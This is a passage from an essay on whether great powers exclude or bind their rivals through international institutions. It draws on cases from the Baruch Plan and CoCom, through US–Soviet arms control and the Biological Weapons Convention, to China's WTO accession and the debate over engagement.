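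The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, documents the shift in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the delegation seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Molotov then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved this on 9 November. But the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had its veto, and states would keep their own plants. The concession addressed Skobel'tsyn's warning but preserved the veto and national ownership, the two things the Americans most wanted to remove.

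At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote could not put the plan into effect, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Talks dragged on into 1948. That November, Soviet delegates had instructions to treat a proposal for national production quotas as useless unless a ban on atomic weapons came with it.

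The Americans offered the Soviet Union a place in the plan, but each side proposed terms the other could not accept.

### Whether the offer was sincere

Doubts about American sincerity begin with Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians now consider him weakly committed to international control, if at all, and they cite the view that he designed the plan as propaganda. He and his team thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949.

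Truman's commitment is harder to judge. He was interested enough to let the proposal go forward, but by mid-1946 he had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes him as unwilling to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July, while the commission was meeting.

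However, Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal report thought their plan could work. In September 1945, just before he retired as secretary of war, Henry Stimson had come to favour a direct arrangement in which the Soviet Union would refrain from building a bomb, and the West would share peaceful atomic technology and promise not to use its bombs. We cannot tell from Baruch's terms whether the United States meant to shut the Soviet Union out, because an honest but nervous government would also want to see controls working before it disarmed.

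The Soviet offer was no more sincere. Holloway points out that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so presenting a reasonable alternative made sense whether or not he wanted an agreement. Four decades later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

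A better American offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. But the United States never tested this by making a valuable concession early on, such as offering to stop making bombs during the talks.

The plan is mixed evidence for Lascurettes's argument. It would have stopped the Soviet Union from acquiring the most powerful weapon of the time, as one would expect of a rule aimed at a rival. But it would also have stopped Britain, and the United States was by then guarding its monopoly even against its closest ally.

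### Molotov leaves Paris

American officials already regarded the Soviet Union as a threat when Marshall offered aid to Europe in June 1947. Truman had asked Congress in March for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communist pressure. Marshall nonetheless left the offer open to all of Europe and said it was not directed against any country.

Kennan's planning staff had recommended this approach in May. They wanted an offer that would make the countries under Soviet control either exclude themselves by rejecting the conditions or stop tying their economies so closely to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government would then be responsible for any division of Europe. The risk was that the Soviet Union would accept, because Congress would probably have balked at paying for its recovery.

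Molotov came to Paris in late June with a large staff, so the Soviet government seems to have considered taking part. He proposed that each country list its own needs and that the Europeans then ask the Americans how much they would give. Bevin and the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, insisted on a joint programme, which required governments to share information about their resources and plans. Both men had privately told American diplomats that they hoped the Soviet Union would refuse. Molotov rejected the joint programme on 2 July and went home. Czechoslovakia had accepted an invitation to the follow-up conference, but Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow and they withdrew their acceptance.

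This fits Lascurettes's argument better than anything before it. The Soviet Union left of its own accord, but the people who set the terms expected it to leave and mostly wanted it to. They had not devised those terms to drive it out, though, since the Americans also demanded joint planning from Britain and France. Joint planning irritated the British, but the Soviet government found it unacceptable because it kept its economic figures secret and wanted to control its neighbours' trade.

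### Containment and the export lists

Kennan had set out his view of Soviet policy in a long telegram from Moscow in February 1946, after Washington asked, among other things, why the Soviet Union would not join the Bretton Woods institutions. He argued that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their rule at home, so no concession would win their trust. In July 1947 he published a fuller version in *Foreign Affairs* under the name "X" and called for "firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He thought Soviet power would eventually break up or mellow if it could not expand. Containment in this form meant keeping the Soviet Union out of a Western order for a long time, though not necessarily forever.

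The policy soon produced an institution meant to exclude the Soviet bloc. In March 1948 the United States began to require licences for exports to Europe to keep useful goods from the bloc. This would achieve little if West European firms sold the same goods, so in November 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries agreed to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which started work in Paris in January 1950. It kept lists of goods that members would refuse to sell to the Soviet bloc, sell only in limited amounts, or monitor. The members did not invite the Soviet Union to join, and it could have stopped being a target only if the rivalry had ended.

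CoCom also shows how much a state depends on its allies when it tries to shut out a rival. CoCom had no treaty, and its decisions needed every member's consent. The West Europeans had traded with the East before the war and still wanted its timber, grain and coal, so they pushed for shorter lists of restricted exports. The Americans could threaten to withhold aid, but a ban that the allies resented and evaded would not have worked. In 1954, under pressure from Britain in particular, the members cut the lists heavily.

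### Why the institutions outlived the threat

The timing of American policy toward the Soviet Union fits Lascurettes's argument. American planners made room for the Soviet Union in 1944 and 1945 and shut it out by 1949. But the timing also fits a simpler story, in which the Soviet government turned down one institution after another and the Americans then stopped designing institutions that included it. The Soviet Union had stayed out of the Bretton Woods institutions before Kennan sent his telegram. After each refusal, the Americans made the next institution less open to the Soviets, so it is hard to tell how much of the exclusion by 1949 came from hostility and how much from experience with earlier refusals.

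In the H-Diplo roundtable, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky agrees that leading states care mainly about keeping rivals down, but says that the book "occasionally overreaches". He finds the argument hard to refute because perceptions of threat are so vague. If the rules change, Lascurettes can point to a threat, and if they stay the same, he can say that leaders saw none. Ashford also finds the thesis plausible, but notes that it is complex for a field with only around twenty possible cases. The historian Timothy Sayle admires the case studies but thinks that Lascurettes gives too little weight to learning.

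Ikenberry, whose work is the book's main target, accepts that powerful states use institutions to discriminate against others and that scholars had paid too little attention to this, but he denies that his own theory leaves it out. He writes that after 1945 the United States defined its order against illiberal alternatives while also binding the democracies together. He also asks why the remaining states would not turn against a leader that had shown itself so hungry for power. Lascurettes replies that every order mixes both motives, and that a leader can shut a rival out only if it persuades enough others to come in. He still thinks leaders worry more about the outsider than about relations among members. The two men are nonetheless closer than their books suggest, and CoCom supports their shared view that an order can bind allies and exclude rivals at the same time.

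The main objection to the exclusion thesis is that most of the institutions outlasted the Soviet Union. If the United States and its allies had built them to fight a rival, they should have needed them less after 1991, but NATO, the alliance with Japan and the Bretton Woods institutions all continued.

Lascurettes has a partial answer. He set out to explain why leaders build orders rather than how long the orders last, and people can found an institution for one reason and keep it for another. He also expects a leading state to keep its rules when it sees no new threat, and counts 1989 as such a case. This explains why the United States wanted to keep the institutions, but it explains less well why its allies did, since they no longer needed protection from a Soviet army. Finally, he argues that the order has not yet faced its real test, which is to survive America's decline and the rise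 of a successor.

CoCom existed only to shut out a rival, and its members dissolved it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. The institutions that also gave their members trade, credit or a say in American decisions stayed open.

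## The case that rivals can bind each other on particular matters

While CoCom's members withheld advanced goods from the Soviet Union, the United States signed nuclear treaties with it. People who think rivals can bind each other base their case on those treaties and on the much older practice of making pacts with distrusted states.

### Alliances that restrain the partner

Lawyers define an alliance as a treaty whose members must aid each other with armed force in stated circumstances. In *Alliances, 1815–1945* (1976, reprinted in 2004), the American historian Paul Schroeder starts from this definition but argues that many alliances also served to control the partner. Signing one gave a state some say in its partner's policy and a claim to be told of it in advance. In April 1854, for example, Prussia allied with Austria largely to keep Austria out of the Crimean War against Russia. Austria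 never fought, though it had other reasons to stay out.

Patricia Weitsman, in *Dangerous Alliances* (2004), uses "tethering" for an alliance that a state makes with a rival to manage the danger between them. In her account, how states respond to a rival depends on how threatened they feel. If the threat is slight, they hedge with loose agreements that keep their options open. As it grows, they tether. If it grows further, they arm and look for allies against the rival, though a state that cannot match the rival may give in. She expects tethering alliances to hold together poorly because the members worry mainly about each other.

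Austria-Hungary and Italy, allies from 1882, fit this description. Many Italians wanted Austrian territory, and the alliance gave Austria-Hungary some assurance that, if it had to fight Russia, Italy would not attack it from behind. Italy stayed neutral when war broke out in 1914 and attacked Austria-Hungary in May 1915.

None of these pacts needed an open government or a leading state much stronger than the rest. If Schroeder and Weitsman are right, some kinds of binding do not require the two conditions that Ikenberry found in the 1945 settlement.

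### The Three Emperors' League

In June 1881 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia signed a secret treaty known as the Three Emperors' League. Austria-Hungary and Russia were rivals for influence in the Balkans, where Ottoman rule was receding. Two of the League's members, Germany and Austria-Hungary, had also secretly promised each other in 1879 to fight together if Russia attacked either of them.

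The treaty's text, in GHDI's *Three Emperors' Treaty with Austria and Russia (June 18, 1881)*, shows what each of them gave up. If one member went to war with a fourth great power, the other two would observe "benevolent neutrality" and try to keep the war from spreading. Russia thus promised not to help France against Germany, and Germany and Austria-Hungary promised not to help Britain against Russia. The promise of neutrality applied to a war with Turkey only if the three had agreed beforehand on its results. They would also allow no change to Turkey's European borders unless all three consented, and would hold Turkey to the rule that closed the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea to warships.

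A separate protocol addressed the likely disputes. Austria-Hungary could annex Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had occupied since 1878, whenever it chose. In return, it would not oppose a union between Bulgaria and neighbouring Eastern Rumelia, which Russia wanted at the time. The three governments told their diplomats in the region to settle differences among themselves and to refer home any they could not. This gave each rival a limited say in the others' Balkan policy.

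Each government had its own reason to sign. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, wanted to keep France without allies. *Berlin, Convention of*, an encyclopaedia entry on the treaty, describes binding Russia to Germany as part of that strategy and reports that the Russian government considered the treaty a necessary evil. Russia was still recovering from its war with Turkey in 1877–78 and wanted the British navy kept out of the Black Sea. All three emperors also feared revolution, and assassins had killed Tsar Alexander II that March.

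The League proved useful in the spring of 1885, when Britain and Russia came close to war over the Afghan border. Germany and Austria-Hungary pressed the Ottoman government to keep the straits closed, which made it much harder for Britain to attack Russia from the south.

It broke down over Bulgaria later that year. In September, rebels in Eastern Rumelia proclaimed the union that the protocol had allowed for. But Russia had since quarrelled with Bulgaria's prince, Alexander of Battenberg, and now opposed the union. Serbia, under Austro-Hungarian protection, attacked Bulgaria and lost, and Austria-Hungary threatened to intervene unless the Bulgarian advance stopped. In August 1886 pro-Russian officers kidnapped the prince. When Russia then tried to bring the country back under its influence, Austria-Hungary objected publicly. The three governments had renewed the treaty in 1884, but in 1887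 Russia refused to renew it with Austria-Hungary.

Bismarck saved part of the arrangement in a treaty with Russia alone, reproduced in GHDI's *Secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia (June 18, 1887)*. His successors let it lapse in 1890, and by early 1894 Russia and France were allies.

A member that left the League lost the neutrality of the other two. Russia valued their neutrality highly in 1885, when its likely enemy was Britain, and much less in 1887, when Austria-Hungary was in its way. The League could handle disputes that its founders had divided up in advance, but it had no way to renegotiate its terms when a member's interests changed.

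### Agreements between undefeated rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union were not allies during the Cold War, so they could not tether each other in Weitsman's sense. They relied mainly on reciprocal limits, which required less of them.

| Agreement | Obligation and numbers | Verification | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Keep one telegraph circuit open between the capitals, with a radio circuit in reserve | Regular test messages | Still in force; the two sides later added satellite links |
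| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five recognised nuclear powers give nobody else the bomb; other members do not build it | International inspectors check nuclear material in states without the bomb | Still in force; members made it permanent in 1995 |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Freeze long-range missile launchers for five years: on land, 1,054 American and about 1,618 Soviet; on submarines, at most 710 and 950 | Satellites and other remote monitoring; a joint commission | Expired in October 1977; both sides said they would keep to it |
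| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | At most two defence sites with 100 interceptors each; one site under a protocol of 1974 | The same | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: 846 American and 1,846 Soviet | Inspectors on site until 2001, plus satellites | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |

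The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. It did not limit what either side could build. It carried typed text rather than speech, to reduce misunderstandings. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain the movements of American aircraft in the Mediterranean before Soviet commanders could misread them.

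The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed most of its obligations on countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. The two rivals submitted identical drafts in August 1967 because both wanted to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Soviet government worried above all about West Germany. The treaty commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but sets no numbers or dates. It therefore shows that rivals can cooperate to bind third parties, including their own allies, but is weaker evidence on whether they can bind each other.

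SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited the two rivals themselves. They agreed to verify compliance from outside, mainly by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide forces. Satellites could count missile silos, which are large and take months to dig, but not the warheads inside a missile. The agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides responded by putting several warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three. The number of warheads rose by thousands while the launchers stayed within the limits.

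The two countries limited missile defences because a country that could protect its whole territory might attack first and hope to shoot down whatever missiles the other had left. The other would build more missiles to get through those defences. By giving up nationwide defences, each side accepted that the other could always retaliate.

The United States and the Soviet Union could raise complaints privately in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help to direct a nationwide defence. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then took the radar down. Monitoring had detected the violation, but the Soviet Union complied only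 after its politics had changed.

The INF Treaty covered smaller, mobile missiles, which satellites could easily lose track of, so the two governments accepted inspectors on their own soil. American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the treaty partly to the 1985 Geneva summit, where President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. They still failed to agree on much larger cuts at Reykjavik the next year, because Reagan would not limit his missile-defence programme.

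In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and Russia denied the accusation. Regular inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

### No limits after New START

China also played a part in the end of New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, objecting to American inspections while Western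 governments supported Ukraine against his invasion. Russia also stopped sharing the data that the treaty required, though Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that both sides said they were keeping to its numerical limits.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China has refused to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Fox News gives estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, and about 1,000 for China by 2030. Russia replied that any talks including other countries should also include Britain and France.

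The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both governments saw a need to start talks soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the United States had declined to hold a dialogue under current conditions. Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no talks on cutting arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

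The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, and Xi urged the other two leaders to uphold it, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. But for the first time since 1972, the United States and Russia have no binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons and are not negotiating a new one.

### A ban without inspectors

In the Biological Weapons Convention, rivals agreed to a ban but set up no way to check compliance. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the convention for signature in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

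The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. American officials therefore saw little risk in a ban they could not verify.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it worked partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but could not disprove it, because fermenters that grow anthrax look much like those that make vaccines. Firm evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director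 who defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Former participants later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspection, the ban did not expose the cheating, and the side that complied could not prove that it had. The case does not show whether inspection would have worked. Inspectors would have needed access to a huge number of ordinary laboratories, and a government willing to hide Biopreparat might have refused to let them in.

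### Did the limits change anything?

Even where rivals kept their agreements, a sceptic can doubt that the agreements changed what they did. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states agree on arms control only when they are friendly enough to hardly need it, because the hostility that creates the need also prevents agreement. On this view, a treaty merely records a balance that already exists. In 1972 neither side could build a defence that would stop a large attack, so neither lost much by promising not to. The launcher freeze roughly matched what both had already built or started. When the United States left the ABM Treaty thirty years later, Russia was too weak to do much in response. It dropped START II, which had never taken effect.

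However, the agreements did change which weapons the two sides built and kept. The United States had begun work on a defence site in Montana and abandoned it after signing the ABM Treaty. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20 missiles, among the most modern it had, and the United States destroyed Pershing II missiles that it had begun deploying in West Germany only in 1983. To meet New START's limits, the US Navy disabled four launch tubes on each of its ballistic-missile submarines. The INF Treaty also seems to have kept American forces from developing a weapon they wanted, because the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a previously banned range sixteen days after leaving the treaty.

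Gray's claim about hostility is harder to assess. Gorbachev was trying to end the Cold War by 1987, so the INF Treaty is weak evidence of how determined rivals behave. SALT I and the ABM Treaty are better evidence, because the American and Soviet governments were still seriously hostile when they agreed to them. Nixon signed both in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after ordering mines laid in the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

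Undefeated rivals can therefore keep limits on particular weapons for decades, if each side can count the other's weapons and would lose something by restarting the competition. The agreements can fail if one party gains an advantage or if an outsider, such as China, builds weapons the members have banned for themselves. They also stayed narrow. The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with radars and missile silos, but it gave the United States no say when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

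### Fusion reactors and space stations

Rivals have pooled technology much less than they have agreed to limit it. The Baruch Plan would have put nuclear technology itself under joint control, and it failed. The two best examples of rivals sharing technology are civilian.

ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Reagan at the same Geneva summit in 1985. The current members, the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea, signed the founding agreement in 2006. They contribute mostly by building parts, and each gets access to the results and to inventions made for the project. This makes leaving awkward for everyone, since a member that quits may leave the reactor without parts it needs. Russia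 stayed in after invading Ukraine in 2022 and later that year shipped a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across.

ITER's members did not share everything. They kept stronger rights over know-how they brought to the project, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons-related fusion research out of it. ITER holds its fuel in place with magnets, a method that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped treating as secret by 1958 because it was far from any practical use. The method is still a long way from supplying power, and even further from providing a military advantage.

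The International Space Station came closer to military technology, because rockets that launch crews are closely related to missiles. Russia joined the project in 1993, and fifteen governments signed the main agreement in 1998. The partners made themselves depend on one another in orbit. The station relies mainly on engines in the Russian section to stay at its proper height, and on the American section for much of its electricity. After the United States retired its space shuttle in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft until 2020. The partnership survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

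Each partner nonetheless owns the modules it supplied. Partners exchange the data they need to connect and operate the modules safely, but need not reveal how their equipment works internally, and American export controls still apply. The United States and Russia had also possessed long-range missiles for decades, so neither could gain much military power from the other's module designs.

Russia was hardly a peer rival when it joined the station. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, the Russian space programme was short of money, and NASA, the American space agency, agreed to pay it $400 million for early joint work. American officials hoped the work would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. The station therefore shows that a partnership can survive the return of rivalry, but not that two peer rivals would have started one.

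Neither project tested whether rivals would share a technology that could quickly make one of them stronger than the other. American policy towards China suggests they might be reluctant. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending its funds on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law authorises the work or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. China was never a partner in the station and began launching its own station in 2021. The two countries still work together on ITER, where any military use is much further away.

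## The case that a rival can join an order built by allies

The United States helped bring China into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for most of the world's economies. That decision rested on the most hopeful view of binding rivals. In this view, allies build an order that makes its members rich, and they admit a rival that wants the same benefits on terms they choose. After some years, the rival's factories, banks and ministries depend on membership, and leaving would be too damaging. The terms could also cover much more of a rival's economy than an arms-control treaty does.

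### Easy to join and hard to overturn

Ikenberry (2008) argued in *The Rise of China and the Future of the West* that China could join the Western order, which he described as "hard to overturn and easy to join". Rising powers had often fought to replace rules that favoured others, but China had less reason to fight because it could grow rich under the existing rules. It also had less chance of winning, because its economy might overtake America's but was unlikely to overtake those of the rich democracies combined. Nuclear weapons had also made war between great powers, the usual way of overthrowing an order, too dangerous.

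The institutions also gave a rising member room to advance. China already had a veto in the UN Security Council. Votes in the International Monetary Fund depend largely on economic size, so a member whose economy grew could expect more votes. The WTO lets members challenge discrimination against their exports, which a fast-growing exporter was likely to face. Ikenberry advised the United States to strengthen these rules while it was still ahead, and to ask what kind of order it would want once it was weaker.

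He pointed to Japan, which never challenged the order even as its economy grew from about 5 per cent of the size of America's in the late 1940s to over 60 per cent by the early 1990s. But unlike China, Japan relied on American forces for its defence throughout, so it is a poor guide to how a rival behaves as it grows.

The policy's best-known phrase, "responsible stakeholder", came from Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state. In *Whither China*, Zoellick (2005) said the United States had spent fifty years fencing in the Soviet Union and thirty years drawing China out, and that China had now joined the system. He urged China to become a stakeholder that works to sustain the system as well as profiting from it. He wanted it to crack down on counterfeiting, explain its military spending, help disarm North Korea and settle its differences with Taiwan peacefully. WTO rules covered counterfeiting,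 but the other requests were not conditions of China's membership in anything, so the United States had no terms to enforce on them. Zoellick added that the United States would hedge in case China used its power badly.

### The price of entry

China joined the WTO in December 2001 after fifteen years of negotiation. The organisation's rules let existing members ask for whatever entry terms they can get, and they asked much more of China than of anyone else. According to the legal scholar Julia Ya Qin's *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (2003), other countries that had joined since 1995 signed a standard text of no more than two pages, while China's text ran to eleven pages, with nine annexes and 143 paragraphs brought in from a separate report.

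Many of these terms were "WTO-plus", meaning they went beyond what the rules require of other members. China had to publish its trade laws before enforcing them, answer anyone's questions about them, usually within thirty days, and translate them within ninety days after they took effect. Qin thought China was almost certain to breach some of these terms, and American officials reported in 2002 that the translations were already late. Other terms were "WTO-minus", meaning they gave members more freedom than usual to restrict Chinese goods. The main ones, from the World Trade Organization's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), show how long the members expected their hold over China to last.

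| Subject | Term | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Right to trade | China lets all firms import and export most goods | Permanent, after a three-year transition |
| Export taxes | China abolishes them, except on listed goods | Permanent |
| Technology transfer | China may not demand it in return for permission to import or invest | Permanent |
| Reviews | WTO bodies examine whether China is keeping its promises | Yearly for eight years, with a final review by year ten |
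| Import surges | Members may restrict a Chinese product that floods their market | Twelve years |
| Dumping cases | Members may disregard Chinese prices when judging whether exporters sell too cheaply | Fifteen years |

China accepted these terms mainly to secure its access to foreign markets. Until then the United States had reviewed China's normal tariff rates every year and could have withdrawn them. Premier Zhu Rongji also wanted outside commitments that would help him push through reforms of state-owned industry. The terms therefore suited some people in the Chinese government, as one would expect from Ikenberry's theory.

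### Twenty years of trade disputes

By the end of 2021, other members had filed 47 WTO complaints against China, including 23 by the United States. China had filed 22, including 16 against the United States. These counts do not show that China was an unusually bad member, because large traders attract complaints, and the United States had faced more than 150 since 1995. China's conduct after losing cases is better evidence of what kind of member it was.

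In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China at the World Trade Organization over its taxes and quotas on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China lost in 2014, partly because it had made a special promise to limit export taxes. Most other members could lawfully have taxed the same exports. China dropped the taxes and quotas the next year.

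China was slower to comply in other cases. A WTO panel found in 2012 that China had discriminated against foreign card companies. China did not let American Express clear payments in Chinese currency until 2020, when Chinese firms already dominated the market.

Complaints worked best against a published tax or quota. They were much less effective against cheap credit from state banks, or against officials who privately pressed foreign investors to hand over technology. China's entry terms banned that pressure, but few companies wanted to testify against a government whose permission they needed. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative said that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", a statement that Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) calls remarkable.

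The same rules applied to the United States. In 2019 and 2022, WTO arbitrators allowed China to retaliate for unlawful American duties, by up to $3.6 billion and $645 million a year respectively. But in 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods without waiting for the WTO to rule. A WTO panel ruled against many of these tariffs in September 2020. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The appeal left the ruling without legal force.

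In 2008, Ikenberry considered the possibility that Western support for the WTO might fade as China came to champion it, but he thought this the less likely outcome. China broke many rules, then changed the specific measures it lost cases over, while the United States, which had set the terms, disabled the WTO's Appellate Body.

### More treaties, and more warheads

China joined arms-control agreements as readily as it joined trade bodies. *China Joins the World* (1999), edited by Elizabeth Economy and Michel Oksenberg, estimates that China had signed 10 to 20 per cent of the agreements open to it in 1970 and 85 to 90 per cent by 1996. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and ratified the ban on chemical weapons in 1997. In July 1996 it carried out the last of its 45 announced nuclear tests, and that September it signed the treaty banning them. Neither China nor the United States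 has ratified the test ban.

China's nuclear exports changed more slowly. After China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear plants that international inspectors could not visit. The next year it agreed not to start new nuclear projects with Iran, and the United States cleared the way for American companies to sell China reactors. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports. It later built two more reactors in Pakistan, which the group's rules would normally forbid, and claimed that an earlier contract covered them.

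These promises made it harder for other countries to get nuclear weapons, but they did not limit the size of China's own arsenal. Outside experts estimate that China had somewhat more than 200 warheads when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and about 600 by 2025.

### What engagement was supposed to achieve

Americans call the policy of drawing China in through trade and diplomacy "engagement". Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked in the Obama administration, attacked it in *The China Reckoning* (*Foreign Affairs*, early 2018). They argued that trade had not opened China's politics or reduced state control of its economy, and that the order had failed to attract or bind China as strongly as Americans expected. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston replied in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019) that critics had misdescribed both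 the policy and its results. Johnston and the critics often talk past each other because the debate mixes three expectations: that China would keep specific rules, accept American leadership, and become democratic.

Engagement worked best on specific rules. In 1997 President Bill Clinton listed areas in which he hoped to draw China into existing arrangements: security partnerships, trade, arms control, the fight against terrorism and crime, the environment and human rights. Johnston finds that China's support for the existing rules has since grown in every area except human rights. His test is generous, since it measures only improvement since 1997, when China was still outside the WTO. His trade figures are mixed. Between 2014 and 2018 China lowered its barriers in eight of 22 service industries and raised them in ten, mostly by small amounts. Johnston also admits that China is an outlier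 on the law of the sea, which Clinton's list left out. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's broad claims to the South China Sea, and China ignored the ruling.

The critics have the better case on American leadership. Johnston replies that no single American-led order exists for China to accept or reject. States follow different rules on different subjects, and China strongly supports some of them, such as the sovereignty of states and the authority of the UN. He notes that most UN members' positions in General Assembly votes in 2015 were closer to China's than to America's. Ikenberry (2011), in *The Future of the Liberal World Order*, thought that China wanted more authority within the order and did not object to its basic principles.

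The International Monetary Fund offers a test of that claim. Its members agreed in 2010 to give China more votes, but the US Congress delayed the change for five years. When it took effect in January 2016, China's share of the votes rose from about 4 to 6 per cent, while the United States kept over 16 per cent, enough to block major decisions. That month, China opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany, although the US government had urged its allies to stay out. The new bank adopted many of the World Bank's rules. This supports Ikenberry's view of Chinese aims, but the United States neither leads the new bank nor belongs to it.

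The expectation that China would become a democracy failed outright, and the argument is over who held it. Johnston shows that officials usually hedged. They expected trade to make Chinese society more liberal but knew that the Communist Party might not follow. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, for example, told the Senate in 1997 that political progress in China was "by no means inevitable". But Johnston also quotes Clinton saying of the growth of liberty in China, "I just think it's inevitable", and Zoellick said that closed politics was "simply not sustainable". Johnston reads these remarks as forecasts of pressure from below. That is fair to the speeches as a whole, but a voter who heard them could reasonably have expected more.

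The journalist James Mann foresaw another outcome in a 2007 book. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) repeats his question: what if China joined the world economy fully and stayed a one-party state? That is roughly what happened. This outcome matters even to people who never expected democracy, because it left other governments unable to see how China makes its decisions. In *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018), the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi offered a simpler explanation for American disappointment. He wrote that Americans have often believed they could remake another country as they wished, and were frustrated when they failed.

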